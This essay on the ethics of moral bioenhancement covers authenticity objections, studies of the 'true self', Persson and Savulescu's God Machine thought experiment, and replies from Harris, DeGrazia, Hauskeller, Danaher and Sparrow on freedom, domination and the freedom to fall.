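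Metapsychology objects that genes do not programme a person in the way the argument seems to suppose. DeGrazia gives the example that his genes enabled him to learn a language, but he speaks English because he grew up among English speakers. If baboons had raised him, he would not speak any language. A gene that favoured kindness would presumably also need a childhood with some kindness in it, so parents who selected the gene would determine less about their daughter than the word "programmed" implies.

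According to a review in Times Higher Education, Habermas accepts that his argument would fail if an alteration before birth widened a person's choices instead of narrowing them. The reviewer finds his response to this objection weak. Some moral enhancements might well widen choices. A boy with better control of his temper, for example, could keep friends and jobs he would otherwise lose. But a girl made so self-sacrificing that she could never put herself first might have fewer choices.

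McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, places Habermas in a line of writers, including C. S. Lewis and the theologian Paul Ramsey, who feared that parents would fix their children's futures and treat them as objects. He tries to explain why these fears resonate with so many people, and concludes that they are not a good reason to prohibit genetic enhancement. This conclusion is compatible with fearing what some parents would do, because some would select a child's character to control her and others would do so for her sake.

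### Children who never chose

Children whose parents enhance them are a harder test for self-creation than Martin is, because they did not create the trait themselves. DeGrazia thinks they have no special reason to find their parents' influence alienating. He thinks the trait becomes theirs when they grow up and endorse it, much as a native language or a religious upbringing becomes a person's own. This is more plausible in some cases than in others, as the example of two imaginary daughters shows.

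Suppose the parents of Clara and Ruth chose genes for a gentle character before their daughters were born. Clara became quick to notice distress. She argues with her parents, has left their church, and is on the whole glad that she cares about people. Ruth became docile. She agrees with whoever spoke last, and when a friend tells her about the genes, she says her parents surely knew best. Both daughters endorse their characters, but only Clara's endorsement is evidence that her character is her own, because Ruth would have endorsed almost any character her parents had given her.

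Erler describes a man who has belonged to a sect for ten years and wholeheartedly wants to obey its guru. His relatives take him away for two weeks and make him talk to outsiders, and he renounces the sect. DeGrazia's condition on influences gives the right verdict here, but only because the sect had left him able to reflect. Ruth cannot get away from her temperament as the man got away from the sect, so the condition can protect her only if it requires, as Huang's criticism suggests, that the influence leave her able to judge it.

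Clara cannot escape her temperament, but neither can a child who is gentle by nature. If being unable to escape a temperament made it foreign, nobody's character would be their own. Clara differs from the naturally gentle child because someone else chose her temperament, which is the concern Habermas raises.

In a sentence quoted by New Humanist, Habermas objects that enhancement ties a person to the "rejected, but irreversible intentions" of others and so keeps him from seeing himself as the "undivided author of his own life". As worded, this objection does not apply to Clara, who has not rejected her parents' intentions. But in the passage about the programmed person, Habermas makes a broader claim, which covers people who are happy with what their parents chose. Clara might be grateful for her gentleness and still feel that her good deeds belong partly to her mother.

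This is a prediction about how people will feel, and no one has yet grown up with genes that her parents chose for kindness. There is some reason to doubt it, because parents who raise a child to be generous also intend the result, and generous adults rarely think that their parents deserve the credit for each gift they make. Clara may feel the same, but her parents could have been people like Ruth's, and she had no say in that.

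### Virtue that nobody earned

Critics of Martin's pill often say that he didn't earn his kindness. This objection is also about authorship, but it concerns what produced a trait as well as who did. On this view, someone who becomes patient through years of struggle has made her own patience, whereas Martin's kindness came from a pill that a chemist made. The President's Council similarly described an identity that people acquire through "natural gift cultivated by genuinely lived experiences". The objection has a precedent in Aristotle's claim that people acquire virtue by habit, and a similar thought is common in everyday life. Erler quotes the sociologist Debra Gimlin's remark that popular culture treats the benefits of cosmetic surgery as inauthentic and therefore undeserved.

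Naturally kind people pose a problem for the claim that virtue must be earned, as they did for the argument from the freedom to fall, because they did not earn their goodness either. Martin's colleague Helen has been warm since she was a small child. She had an easy temperament and patient parents, and chose neither. If virtue requires effort, Helen's warmth is not a virtue, and her friends are mistaken when they call her kind. But if she is kind without having earned it, Martin's kindness cannot fall short merely because it is unearned.

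A determined critic could accept the first option. Immanuel Kant held that a naturally cold man who helps others from duty alone shows a moral worth that sympathetic people lack when they help from inclination. On this view, Martin was more admirable in the old days, whenever he had to make himself visit his sister. But few people would want to raise their children to be cold so that they could earn their kindness later. Most parents try to make kindness come easily, and think this does some good for the child and everyone around her.

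We can separate the credit a person deserves for having a trait from the credit she deserves for achieving it. People admire a recovering alcoholic for each sober evening more than they admire someone who never liked drink, but they do not conclude that the second person is less sober. Martin deserves no credit for a struggle he avoided, but he may deserve some for deciding to become kinder, a decision Helen never had to make. Similarly, Erler says that using a drug to remove one's unconscious racial prejudice can be an authentic choice because it expresses a commitment to racial equality.

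Erler's discussion of love also gives reason to doubt that effort makes a feeling more truly one's own. He imagines a woman whose mother neglected her and who is afraid of doing the same. Before her first child arrives, she works in a nursery and watches films of cute babies. When the child is born she loves her at once, which she would not have done without the preparation. Her love is unnatural, in the sense that she arranged it, but it seems no less valuable than any other mother's. Some of her methods were hard work, but watching films was not, and it would be odd to value her love less if the films had helped most.

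The critic has a better point about what practice teaches. As a child, Helen felt warmly towards people, but she also shared toys, hurt friends by accident, apologised, and learned that some people in trouble want company while others want to be left alone. A pill might give Martin her feelings without her judgement, and he might smother his sister with attention she doesn't want. Erler fears this about oxytocin, which he considers promising but seriously limited. It could make a person who trusts too little trust far too much, leaving him an easy victim for a killer who pretends to be injured to lure people into a van. It might also make the sadist nicer without helping him understand that what he did was wrong.

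Erler denies that this must happen. The capacity for moral insight depends on the brain, so he sees no reason in principle why a drug could not help someone acquire it, whether insight comes from reason, as Kantians believe, or from feelings such as empathy. He also suggests combining drugs with moral education. On the most plausible reading of Martin's case, the pill gives him at forty roughly what Helen had at four, and he still has to do the learning himself. After ten years of this, much of his kindness would come from practice, which would satisfy Aristotle's requirement.

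A last doubt is that Martin might have to take the pill for the rest of his life. Erler mentions the suggestion that a trait must last for some time before it counts as a person's own. If Martin's kindness vanished whenever he forgot a dose, his sister could fairly say that it wasn't very deep. But people don't generally think this way about medicines. *Authenticity* notes the common intuition that drugs for clinical depression restore a patient without changing who she fundamentally is, though not everyone shares it for other disorders. Martin would also be choosing each day to be kind by taking the pill, which gives him at least some claim to that kindness.

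If Martin does own his kindness less fully than Helen owns hers, the loss is mainly his. Leuenberger (2026) argues that people make meaningful actions their own by acting authentically, and that the more an action is a person's own, the more meaning it adds to her life. On that view, the nights at the hospital might mean less in Martin's life than they would in Helen's, though his sister had the same company either way. This would give him a reason to prefer another route to kindness if one were available, but no reason to stay cold, since he would then have gone home instead of keeping his sister company.

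### What people believe about the moral self

The authenticity objection gets much of its force from a widespread feeling that moral character lies close to the core of a person. *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, reports five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider essential to who someone is. Participants rated moral traits, such as honesty and kindness, as more essential than any other mental faculty, including memory, which philosophers since John Locke have treated as central to personal identity. Memories still mattered a good deal, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, while perception mattered about as little as purely physical traits.

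If moral traits are fundamental to the self, people should be warier of moral enhancement than of other kinds. In four studies from 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve social, emotional and cognitive abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self than less fundamental ones such as concentration. This fits the objection, but it shows only what people would avoid. Someone may decline a drug that would make her kinder because she fears for her identity, or because she thinks she is already kind enough.

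Other studies point the opposite way. Erler describes experiments by Newman, Knobe and colleagues in which participants read about imaginary people who behaved well, badly or neutrally, such as an honest chief executive, a dishonest one, and someone who chose red wine over white. Participants then rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person was calling him or her to behave differently. They agreed significantly more when the behaviour was bad, although nothing in the stories hinted at a better self underneath. In a further study, conservatives were more inclined to see a person's true self emerge when a gay man stopped having sex with men and married a woman, and liberals when a sexist came to believe in equality.

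People who think like this should not find Martin's kindness inauthentic. They assume there was a good man beneath the coldness, so they will tend to see the pill as releasing him. They would see a drug that made Helen cruel as a betrayal of who she is, even if it worked in the same way and she took it just as willingly. This is a problem for critics who appeal to the ordinary sense of what is truly one's own, because people are most likely to accept a drug's effects as a person's own when the drug makes that person better, which is what moral enhancement aims to do.

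The studies don't prove that the kind Martin is the real one. Erler thinks the participants were mistaken, because some people are fundamentally manipulative or lacking in empathy, and upbringing alone does not explain psychopathy. But the studies do give reason to distrust confident claims about authenticity from either side. If liberals and conservatives each find their own values in other people's true selves, a critic who is sure that the new Martin is a fake should ask whether she would be as sure if she disliked the old one more.

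Riis and his colleagues also found that when they changed an advertising slogan so that a drug seemed to enable a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested, and the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. Since the drug was the same, much of the original reluctance must have depended on how people thought of the change in themselves, and a seller who understood this could overcome it by rewording an advertisement.

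People seem to care about the means of enhancement as well as how it is described. In 2017 Jona Specker, Maartje Schermer and Peter Reiner reported a survey of about 300 Americans, who imagined that their own thirteen-year-old was either bullying a schoolmate or being bullied. A four-week programme would increase the bully's empathy through either a daily pill or a daily video game, depending on the version. The pill troubled people significantly more, and most opposed using drugs for this purpose while remaining open to other methods. Neither programme gives the child arguments or requires much effort, so the objections from reasoning and from earned virtue apply about equally to both. The difference in people's reactions may owe more to ordinary caution about giving a child a drug every day.

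## The God Machine and how much freedom is worth

A pill that makes someone kinder usually leaves her able to be cruel, so the objection from the freedom to fall has little force against it. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a technology that would take away some of that freedom, and argued that it might still be worth having.

In their 2016 reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu describe the God Machine as a computer that monitors all the mental states of every human being and can change them within nanoseconds, without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide to commit an act such as murder, torture or rape, or has just decided to, the machine makes her change her mind or forget the idea. Nobody could commit these acts intentionally while it was running, and Persson and Savulescu say that one may also imagine it preventing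 unintentional ones. It would not interfere with decisions to steal something small or cheat on taxes, or with any decent decision.

They limit the machine to grave wrongs because they regard any interference with freedom as bad in itself, so that only preventing a greater evil, such as someone's death, can justify it. This limit is a problem for their larger argument. The machine would stop a man who decided to release a plague, but it would do nothing about climate change, which comes from billions of acts such as flying, eating and heating homes, none of them wrong enough for the machine to block.

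Persson and Savulescu do not expect anyone to build the machine in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to ask whether the revulsion most people feel at the idea is rationally justified. After all, people are glad when the police uncover a terrorist plot in time, and the machine would be a particularly effective way of stopping such plots.

### The idle mechanism and the locked room

The God Machine develops from an example that Persson and Savulescu adapt from Frankfurt. Suppose that Nora is nursing a rich aunt who has left her half a house in her will. One night it occurs to Nora that nobody would question a double dose of morphine. She thinks about what she owes her aunt, feels ashamed, and measures out the usual dose. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced her to decide on the usual dose if she had begun to decide on the double one, but it was never triggered.

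Persson and Savulescu see no reason why the mechanism would make Nora less praiseworthy, since she decided for the same reasons as a woman without one. On their view, a person's responsibility depends on what actually led to her decision, not on what would have happened if she had started to decide differently. Under the God Machine everyone would live with such a mechanism, but it would act only against grave wrongs, so most people would be in Nora's position all their lives.

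Harris compares her to someone who does not know that the room she is in is locked. She may be happy to stay, but she is not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that she is not free to leave but deny that this makes her decision to stay unfree. She believes she could go, thinks it over and decides to stay, and her state of mind could be the same if the door were open.

Persson and Savulescu then suppose that she has no idea whether the door is locked and doesn't get up to check, because she wants to stay anyway. She freely refrains from checking, since she could have checked. They infer that she also stays freely, because it would be peculiar if her freedom in staying depended on something she freely chose not to find out.

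This inference is weaker than it looks. Whether someone acts freely often depends on facts that she could have checked and didn't. A man who signs a contract without reading it has freely skipped the reading, but if the clerk has swapped the pages, the man has not freely given away his house. It helps Persson and Savulescu that the man does not know what he is doing when he signs, whereas the woman knows that she is staying in a room. So their conclusion may be right, but the first version of the case supports it better than the second.

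Harris appeals to John Locke's example of a man in a locked room who stays because he wants to talk to his companion. The man stays voluntarily, but he is not at liberty because he could not have left. Harris has shown that the man lacks liberty, and Persson and Savulescu have shown that he stays voluntarily. Praise and blame seem to depend on voluntariness rather than liberty. If the companion were ill and the man had stayed to look after him, the companion would hardly withdraw his thanks on learning that the door had been locked, though he might if he learned that the man had first tried to leave.

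### Losses that nobody notices

Harris gives other examples meant to show that people can lose freedom without ever finding out. Suppose the government has secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, but you are proud of the passport and reassured by it, and your reassurance now rests on an illusion. Or suppose the God Machine erases Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, and he never has occasion to speak it again before he dies. He thinks he would obviously have suffered a loss. He says that Persson and Savulescu must deny this, because they seem to believe that people have a capacity only while they use it.

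The examples are convincing, but they don't contradict Persson and Savulescu, who say outright that people under the machine would not be free to commit grave wrongs, or even able to. They hold that a person who never wanted to commit such a wrong still refrains freely. Similarly, if the government cancels the passport of a woman who stays at home all her life because she loves her garden, she loses something, but she still stays at home of her own accord.

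Harris's most moving example concerns seriously ill people who hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. He imagines that the machine has replaced the tablets with sugar pills, and that the patients die naturally without ever learning of the switch. They have certainly been wronged, because they relied on a choice they did not have. But the machine as Persson and Savulescu describe it would not do this, since a person who ends her own life does not kill anyone against their will. The example also owes its force to the value of the option, because people take comfort in knowing that they could end their suffering, while hardly anyone is comforted by being able to torture a child.

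Harris supports the example with a speech from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, in which Cassius says that his power to kill himself frees him from Caesar's tyranny. Cassius soon helps stab Caesar instead. It is unclear whether the God Machine would allow this, because Persson and Savulescu say that it should always block the killing of innocent people, and the conspirators dispute Caesar's innocence. Being able to choose some killings may therefore have a value that being able to choose torture or rape never has.

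### Duties that nobody could break

According to Harris, Persson and Savulescu's view of the locked room would refute the maxim that "ought" implies "can". They reply that a person must be able to do her duty but need not be able to neglect it. This reply fits the locked room well. If a child in the room needs looking after, the woman ought to stay, whether or not the door is locked.

The disagreement therefore depends on the principle of alternative possibilities. Harris says it is highly controversial whether Frankfurt's cases refute the principle, and he is right. Philosophers who defend it, such as David Widerker and Robert Kane, ask what triggers the hidden mechanism. If some earlier sign shows infallibly what Nora is about to decide, then earlier events have already settled her decision, and an incompatibilist will therefore deny that it is free. If there is no such sign, the mechanism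 has to wait until she begins to decide. In that case she had an alternative, because she could have begun to decide on the double dose.

The God Machine may act just before or just after a decision. If it acts afterwards, Nora could have decided to kill her aunt, and her decision would have stood for a few nanoseconds before the machine reversed it. A defender of the principle should find this much less troubling, because Nora's choice could have gone the other way and the machine plays no part in good choices. If the machine acts beforehand, it has to predict what people will decide, and someone who believes in undetermined choices may doubt that any computer could do this reliably.

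### The people whose minds it changes

Nora's brother Victor will inherit the other half of the house. One evening he decides to smother his aunt with a pillow, the machine changes his mind, and he goes home. Nobody would praise him for sparing her. Persson and Savulescu don't claim that he refrained freely, and they couldn't, because the Frankfurt case applies only when the mechanism doesn't intervene. They argue that people who would never have needed the machine remain free, and concede that those who did need it lose their freedom at the moment it acts.

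It is also unclear what happens in Victor's mind. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* questions whether the machine is intelligible, given established views on how beliefs and desires relate to intentions. Victor wants the house, hates his aunt, and believes that he can kill her unseen. If the machine removes only his decision to kill her, these desires and beliefs remain, and he will probably soon decide to do it again. The machine might have to intervene repeatedly, each time making him abandon a plan that still seemed good to him. Making him forget the plan would not help for long, because his hatred would soon lead him to think of it again.

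The machine could avoid this by also removing the hatred. But it would then change his feelings as well as his decisions, whereas Persson and Savulescu describe a device that blocks decisions and does not improve motives. This is a problem for the thought experiment more than for the moral argument, because a machine that had to intervene a hundred times in one evening would still save the aunt.

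The machine might affect Nora too, even if it never intervened in her thinking. The locked door cannot influence the woman's thinking because she doesn't know it is locked. But Persson and Savulescu also imagine that a democratically elected assembly would review the machine, so the public would know about it. Nora would then know that she could never have given the double dose. Since people don't notice when the machine intervenes, she also couldn't tell whether shame or the machine had stopped her that night. Most people have never come close to murdering anyone and could easily live with this. It would be harder for a man who had once been violent and was learning to trust himself, because he could never be sure that the self-control was his.

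People might also begin to treat the machine as a judge. A general who wondered whether an air raid was too brutal could decide to order it and, if the machine left his decision unchanged, take that as proof that the raid was acceptable. Harris's concern that enhancement bypasses moral reasoning fits this case better than it fits most drugs. Sparrow argues that the machine could make even people like Nora unfree, because it would give others power over them.

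### Whether the machine is a moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu say the God Machine does not count as moral enhancement, because it does not strengthen anyone's motivation to do right. Victor is as greedy and spiteful after the intervention as before it. They defend the machine only as a limit on freedom that preventing terrible harm can justify.

Harris regards this as a retreat from their 2008 paper, which had called for enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction. The God Machine would ensure this, but they now say it isn't moral enhancement, and the drugs they do count as enhancement cannot ensure it. Harris accuses them of contradicting themselves by holding both that people should be motivated to choose well and that a machine should stop them from choosing badly. He thinks calling such control an enhancement would be a "monstrous perversion"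 of the idea.

In *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu reply that they were discussing two kinds of intervention. Moral enhancement need not undermine freedom. Some other interventions promote moral behaviour but reduce freedom, and these might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being. They are right that these claims are consistent, just as a government can consistently run both schools and prisons.

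Harris nevertheless has a good point about the argument from Ultimate Harm. If one or two malevolent people are enough to destroy everything, only a guarantee removes the danger. The God Machine offers that guarantee, so the premise supports it better than it supports any drug, even though Persson and Savulescu do not count the God Machine as enhancement.

Whether such a device is called moral bioenhancement decides very little. DeGrazia counts better behaviour as a kind of moral improvement, so he can describe a brain chip that reverses wicked decisions as moral bioenhancement. He still says the chip would take away the person's freedom to perform the acts it blocks, even if the person welcomed it. Persson and Savulescu use different words, but they agree with him about what the device does, and all three think it could be worth the loss of freedom.

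### Slavery, law and learning from mistakes

Harris thinks living under the machine is like selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that he exaggerates, and compare the machine to a social contract that subjects everyone to laws. Laws restrict freedom, but nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves, because they have so much freedom left. The machine would never interfere in where someone sleeps, what she eats or whom she marries, as a slave's master can.

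Savulescu and Persson acknowledge that the comparison with law is not exact. People can break a law if they risk the punishment, but they could not commit a murder that the machine blocked. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes a passage from their 2012 paper in which they play this difference down. They say that people are already not free to commit serious crimes, because the law prohibits them on pain of punishment, and that the machine would only make these crimes strictly impossible. They add that if this is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it.

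This passage conflates two kinds of unfreedom. A law against murder gives Victor a reason not to kill his aunt but leaves the decision to him, while the machine makes the decision for him. Being able to break a law is sometimes very valuable. In the nineteenth century, Americans who hid fugitive slaves broke the law, and a machine that enforced the laws of the time would have stopped them. Persson and Savulescu can answer that their machine blocks only the gravest wrongs, whatever the law says. It is hard to think of a situation in which the ability to commit rape has done anyone any good. So the difference between law and machine matters less if the machine prevents only a few kinds of atrocity than it would if the machine enforced a whole criminal code.

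Harris also objects that the machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu point out that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as petty theft. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells his brother about a couple who systematically abused their little daughter. Ivan has heard people say that they could not have known good and evil without such things, and he asks why anyone should know it "when it costs so much".

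Ivan's question is a good one, because one person learns the lesson while another suffers for it. Most people also learn that torture is wrong without torturing anyone. A murderer who repents may understand something about himself that he could not have learned otherwise, but it would be strange to tell his victim's family that this made up for some of what he did.

### DeGrazia's two trades

Persson and Savulescu hold that the freedom people exercise when they commit atrocities has negligible value compared with the harm to the victims. They add that no right to autonomy extends to committing atrocities. DeGrazia makes a broader case for weighing freedom against other goods. He thinks moral bioenhancement generally leaves people free, but he asks what would follow if it didn't. He points out that people act more or less freely depending on the pressures on them, so an action can count as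 free and still be much less free than the freest actions. He sees no reason to rule out trading some of this freedom for other goods.

In DeGrazia's first example, people have found a reasonable way to measure how freely someone acts, and moral bioenhancement reduces everyone's freedom by 25 per cent compared with the present average. In return, war and starvation end, and everyone has the basic necessities of life. He would accept the reduction if there were no other way to get these results.

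It is hard to say what a quarter less freedom would be like. People might feel a constant mild pressure to be helpful, or they might act under compulsion one day in four, which sounds much worse. DeGrazia's readers may accept the trade because they imagine the mild pressure. But the example leaves out a point in his favour, which is that war and starvation also destroy freedom. Conscripts have to follow orders, starving parents have few choices left, and the dead have none. If freedom can be measured and added up, a world without war might contain more of it, even after everyone had given up a quarter.

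DeGrazia's other example resembles the God Machine on a smaller scale. A computer chip in a man's brain reverses any decision he makes to commit rape or sexually abuse a child. It completely removes his freedom to do these two things, but leaves the rest of his freedom intact and has no harmful side effects. DeGrazia does not consider this a great loss. He suggests that the man might even have more freedom overall, because the chip could keep him out of prison.

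This last argument applies only to people who would otherwise offend and go to prison. The millions of people under the God Machine who would never have committed a crime give up an ability and are spared no time in prison. They do gain safety from everyone else, which is a large benefit to them as possible victims, but a person who never fears attack may hardly notice it. The chip also leaves the man's desires as they were, so he might spend decades wanting something and repeatedly finding that he has decided against it. Douglas's repeat offender, who asks for a treatment that weakens the desire, would probably have a better life.

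DeGrazia supports both trades with the claim that moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is, because people want a better world and only people can bring it about. He acknowledges that he asserts this without argument and trusts most readers to agree. They probably will, because a child rescued from drowning still survives if the rescuer acted under pressure.

### Freedom and survival

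Harris takes the opposite side in his original article, writing that the strength to resist temptation is worthless without the freedom to fall, and that "I, like so many others, would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival". This deserves respect as a statement about his own life. Many people have died for freedom, and others admire them for it.

But the people who died for freedom mostly died for the freedom to vote, worship, speak or govern themselves, which the God Machine would leave alone, and none died for the ability to commit rape. Harris also speaks of giving up his own survival, whereas the machine protects other people's. Nora's aunt may value her life more than her nephew's freedom to kill her, and Harris's willingness to die for liberty gives him no authority to make that choice for her. And if Persson and Savulescu are right about Ultimate Harm, nobody would be left to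 enjoy the freedom that Harris preferred to survival.

His statement is a stronger objection to DeGrazia's first trade, in which everyone loses a quarter of a general freedom that they use all day. It makes sense to say that some comforts are not worth that loss, though an end to starvation is much more than a comfort. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* also quotes Bronstein, who asks whether moral perfection is worth the loss of human autonomy on a large scale. Bronstein's doubt would apply to a version of the God Machine that also corrected unkind remarks and broken promises, though the original does not aim at perfection. By Persson and Savulescu's own rule, such a version would be wrong, because an unkind remark is too small an evil to justify interfering with someone's mind.

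Those who place great weight on the freedom to fall still have to explain why it outweighs the harm people do with it. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* argues that the objection lacks this explanation, even on Pugh's Aristotelian reading of Harris, which is meant to defend him against the God Machine example.

### Little Alex

Michael Hauskeller, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, tries to supply the explanation with what he calls the Little Alex problem, after the young thug in *A Clockwork Orange*. When the Ludovico technique has made Alex too sick to hurt anyone, the streets are safer, but many readers feel that something has gone badly wrong. The prison chaplain in the novel wonders whether a man who chooses to be bad might in some way be better than a man who has goodness forced on him. Hauskeller's argument goes roughly as follows:

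1. A world in which people have moral freedom and some of them do evil is better than a world with neither moral freedom nor evil.
2. Moral bioenhancement that made people unable to do evil would replace a world of the first kind with one of the second.
3. So it would make the world worse, even though it put an end to evil.

The second premise is doubtful for drugs, since most would only make wrongdoing less attractive. It is not quite true of the God Machine either, which prevents only the gravest wrongs and leaves people free to commit lesser ones. The argument works best against an imaginary technology that made all wrongdoing impossible.

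The first premise resembles a familiar answer to the question of why a good God permits evil. Douglas describes this answer, which holds that the freedom to do evil is valuable enough to make up for all the evil people do with it. He does not need to reject it, because he can point to treatments that leave that freedom in place. Hauskeller does need something like it, and its plausibility surely depends on how much evil there is. Many people would accept some theft and cruelty for the sake of a free world, but far fewer would accept the twentieth century's wars, and it is unclear how we could use the argument to decide how much evil is too much.

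Alex is also a complicated example because his treatment does other harm. It leaves him unable to defend himself when his former victims beat him, and it spoils the classical music he loves. The government then shows him off as a political success. A reader may be appalled by any of this without believing that his freedom to hurt people was worth having. To see how much the lost freedom contributes to that reaction, we have to imagine the change without the misery. Victor goes home from his aunt's house feeling perfectly well and enjoys his records. His case still causes some discomfort, because something has altered his mind, but much less than Alex's does.

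### Whether freedom makes bad deeds better

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, attacks Hauskeller's first premise. He argues that moral freedom is not good in itself but works more like a catalyst, changing the value of other things. Doing a good deed freely makes it better, and doing a bad deed freely makes it worse.

An example shows why this view is attractive. A man having an epileptic seizure on a railway platform falls against a stranger, who dies under a train. On another platform, a man kills a stranger by pushing him in front of a train because he feels like it. If moral freedom were good in itself, the second death would be better than the first in one respect, because it resulted from a free choice, but nobody thinks it is. The second man's freedom makes the death a murder instead of a terrible accident. Freedom also makes good deeds better. A woman who gives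 her brother a kidney because she wants him to live has done something finer than a woman whose family bullied her into it, even though both brothers recover.

A defender of Hauskeller might reply that the murderer's freedom still has some value, since he could have walked away and may yet repent. But the value there lies in walking away or repenting, and Danaher's account already covers these as good things that a free person might do.

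The account alone does not show that a world without evil would be better than a free one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unfree good deed is worth 1, an unfree grave wrong is worth −10, and freedom triples both. A free world with 95 good deeds and 5 grave wrongs has a total of 285 − 150 = 135, while an unfree world with 100 good deeds has a total of 100. The free world is better, as Hauskeller says. But if the free world has 93 good deeds and 7 grave wrongs, its total falls to 69, and the unfree world is better. On Danaher's view, then, whether the first premise is true depends on how well people behave.

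The God Machine does better than either world on these figures, because it blocks the wrongs and leaves the other deeds free. Its total is 285 even if refraining adds nothing for the five people whose minds it changes. It would also do better with other figures, as long as grave wrongs are bad and free good deeds are worth clearly more than unfree ones. This result depends on Persson and Savulescu's claim, drawn from the Frankfurt case, that a machine which never acts on Nora leaves her good deeds as free as they were.

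Harris would dispute that claim about Nora's decision on the morphine, since she could not have given the fatal dose. If he is right, Nora and everyone else lose the extra value of having freely refrained from murder. But the machine has no power over whether she sits up with her aunt, reads to her or loses patience with her, so those choices keep their full value. People also rarely give one another much credit for not committing murder.

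## The power of those who enhance over those who are enhanced

The calculation that favours the God Machine assumes that the machine has no power over Nora's ordinary kindness, such as sitting up with her aunt. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, would deny this. A computer that can change any thought within nanoseconds could send Nora to bed or make her abandon her aunt. It leaves these choices alone only because someone set it to block grave wrongs and nothing else.

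Sparrow argues that moral bioenhancement threatens freedom because the people who do the enhancing will have power over the people they enhance. Borrowing a phrase from John Rawls, he says the real concern is "political not metaphysical", and he thinks both sides of the debate have overlooked it. Savulescu and Persson, like DeGrazia, argue that moral bioenhancement can leave people free whichever account of free will is right. Sparrow calls this argument too swift, because it covers only which options a person has and leaves out that freedom is also a relation between people.

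### The kindly master

Sparrow takes his account of freedom from *Republicanism* (1997), by the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit imagines a slave whose benevolent master could thwart any of his plans but never does. The slave lives as he pleases, but he could lose everything he enjoys if the master's mood changed. Most people think the slave is still unfree. Pettit's explanation is that the slave lives under domination, which means that someone else has a power to interfere with him that he does not control, whether or not that person uses it.

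Sparrow argues that the God Machine dominates people in the same way, since its techniques would work as well on a decision to join a trade union as on a decision to commit murder. The machine never interferes with decent people, as Persson and Savulescu point out, but the master never interferes with his slave either. Sparrow concludes that by removing people's freedom to fall, the machine "removes their freedom altogether".

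"Altogether" is too strong, because domination comes in degrees. If nobody could reprogram it, DeGrazia's chip, which reverses only decisions to commit rape or child abuse, would not let anyone change how its bearer votes. The God Machine is much more dangerous because it can control any motive, even though it is programmed to correct only a few. How far such a device dominates people depends on what it could do and who could change its instructions, and very little on how often it acts.

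Sparrow also links freedom to responsibility. When we ask whether someone acts freely, he says, we are partly asking whether her choices are her own or reflect another's will. Pettit's example doesn't support this link. If the slave shares his supper with a hungry traveller, the traveller should thank the slave, even though the master could have forbidden it. Nora likewise deserves full credit for looking after her aunt. Domination gives her a complaint against whoever controls the machine, but it doesn't make her less virtuous. Persson and Savulescu could therefore be right about the Frankfurt case without answering Sparrow's objection.

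### Education and manipulation

Defenders of moral drugs often compare them with moral education, which also shapes people's motives. Sparrow answers with an argument from Habermas. Suppose a father wants his eight-year-old daughter to stop mocking a boy who stammers. He tells her how the boy must feel. She replies that everyone does it and that the boy laughs too, and her father has to find an answer. He could instead put a drug in her orange juice that makes mockery lose its appeal.

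In Habermas's terms, the father who talks to his daughter engages in communicative action. He addresses her as a moral equal, owes her reasons that she should accept, and must be open to changing his mind if her reasons are better. The father who uses the drug treats her as an object, and his action can be judged only by whether it works. Sparrow concludes that the drug reduces her freedom and the conversation does not, even if both leave her brain in exactly the same state. On his view, her freedom depends on how the change came about and how she and her father related to each other.

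On this view, a man whom the state has drugged into kindness differs from his naturally kind brother because only the first has had someone else's will imposed on him. The argument from the freedom to fall gave critics no way to distinguish the two.

Small children are a difficult case for Sparrow, because an infant cannot answer back. He says parents must still have reasons they could give if asked. He also concedes in a note that Habermas may neglect how much moral education consists of "brute conditioning" and underestimate how far children could resist the effects of genetic interventions. He thinks the contrast between moral education and genetic intervention still holds, because it concerns the logic of each and not its effectiveness.

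A mother who stops a two-year-old from biting by frowning and carrying her away is not exchanging arguments with her. She can explain herself when her daughter is older, but so could a mother who had used a safe drug. If willingness to give reasons later is enough, it excuses both. The clearer difference is that a child can defy a frown, and two-year-olds often do. But a critic who relies on this difference is appealing to how easily a child can resist, which Sparrow says is not the point.

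Indoctrination also makes Sparrow's contrast harder to apply. A school that makes pupils chant the leader's virtues and beats anyone who asks questions uses language all day, but it does not treat them as equals. A psychiatrist who explains a drug, answers her patient's objections and stops the treatment when he asks treats him as someone entitled to reasons, even though the drug does not work by giving him reasons. Teachers and doctors can each treat people in either of the two ways Sparrow describes.

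Pugh examines a similar objection, based on freedom as a relation between people, in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*. He thinks this objection may avoid a powerful criticism of Harris, because it aims to explain why the lost freedom matters so much. But he finds it harder to reconcile with Levy's parity principle, which gives no weight to whether an intervention is biological. A critic could remove the tension by objecting to anyone who alters other people's motives without answering to them, including a propagandist or a prison governor who secretly chooses a calming paint. This view is consistent, but it is no longer an objection to moral bioenhancement in particular.

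### Enhancing oneself

Sparrow accepts that people who medicate themselves may become more autonomous, because they can better live by the desires they endorse. At worst, he thinks, this is "the tyranny of an earlier self over a later self", to which people have a right within limits. His example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Sparrow remarks that Ulysses could also have drunk so much wine that he couldn't reach the helm.

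Savulescu, Douglas and Persson write in *Reply to Commentaries* that an enhancement that restricts the freedom to do wrong would most plausibly preserve autonomy if the person chose it autonomously and it worked by weakening a desire that restricts her autonomy. A man who hates his own rages and asks for a drug to calm them meets both conditions.

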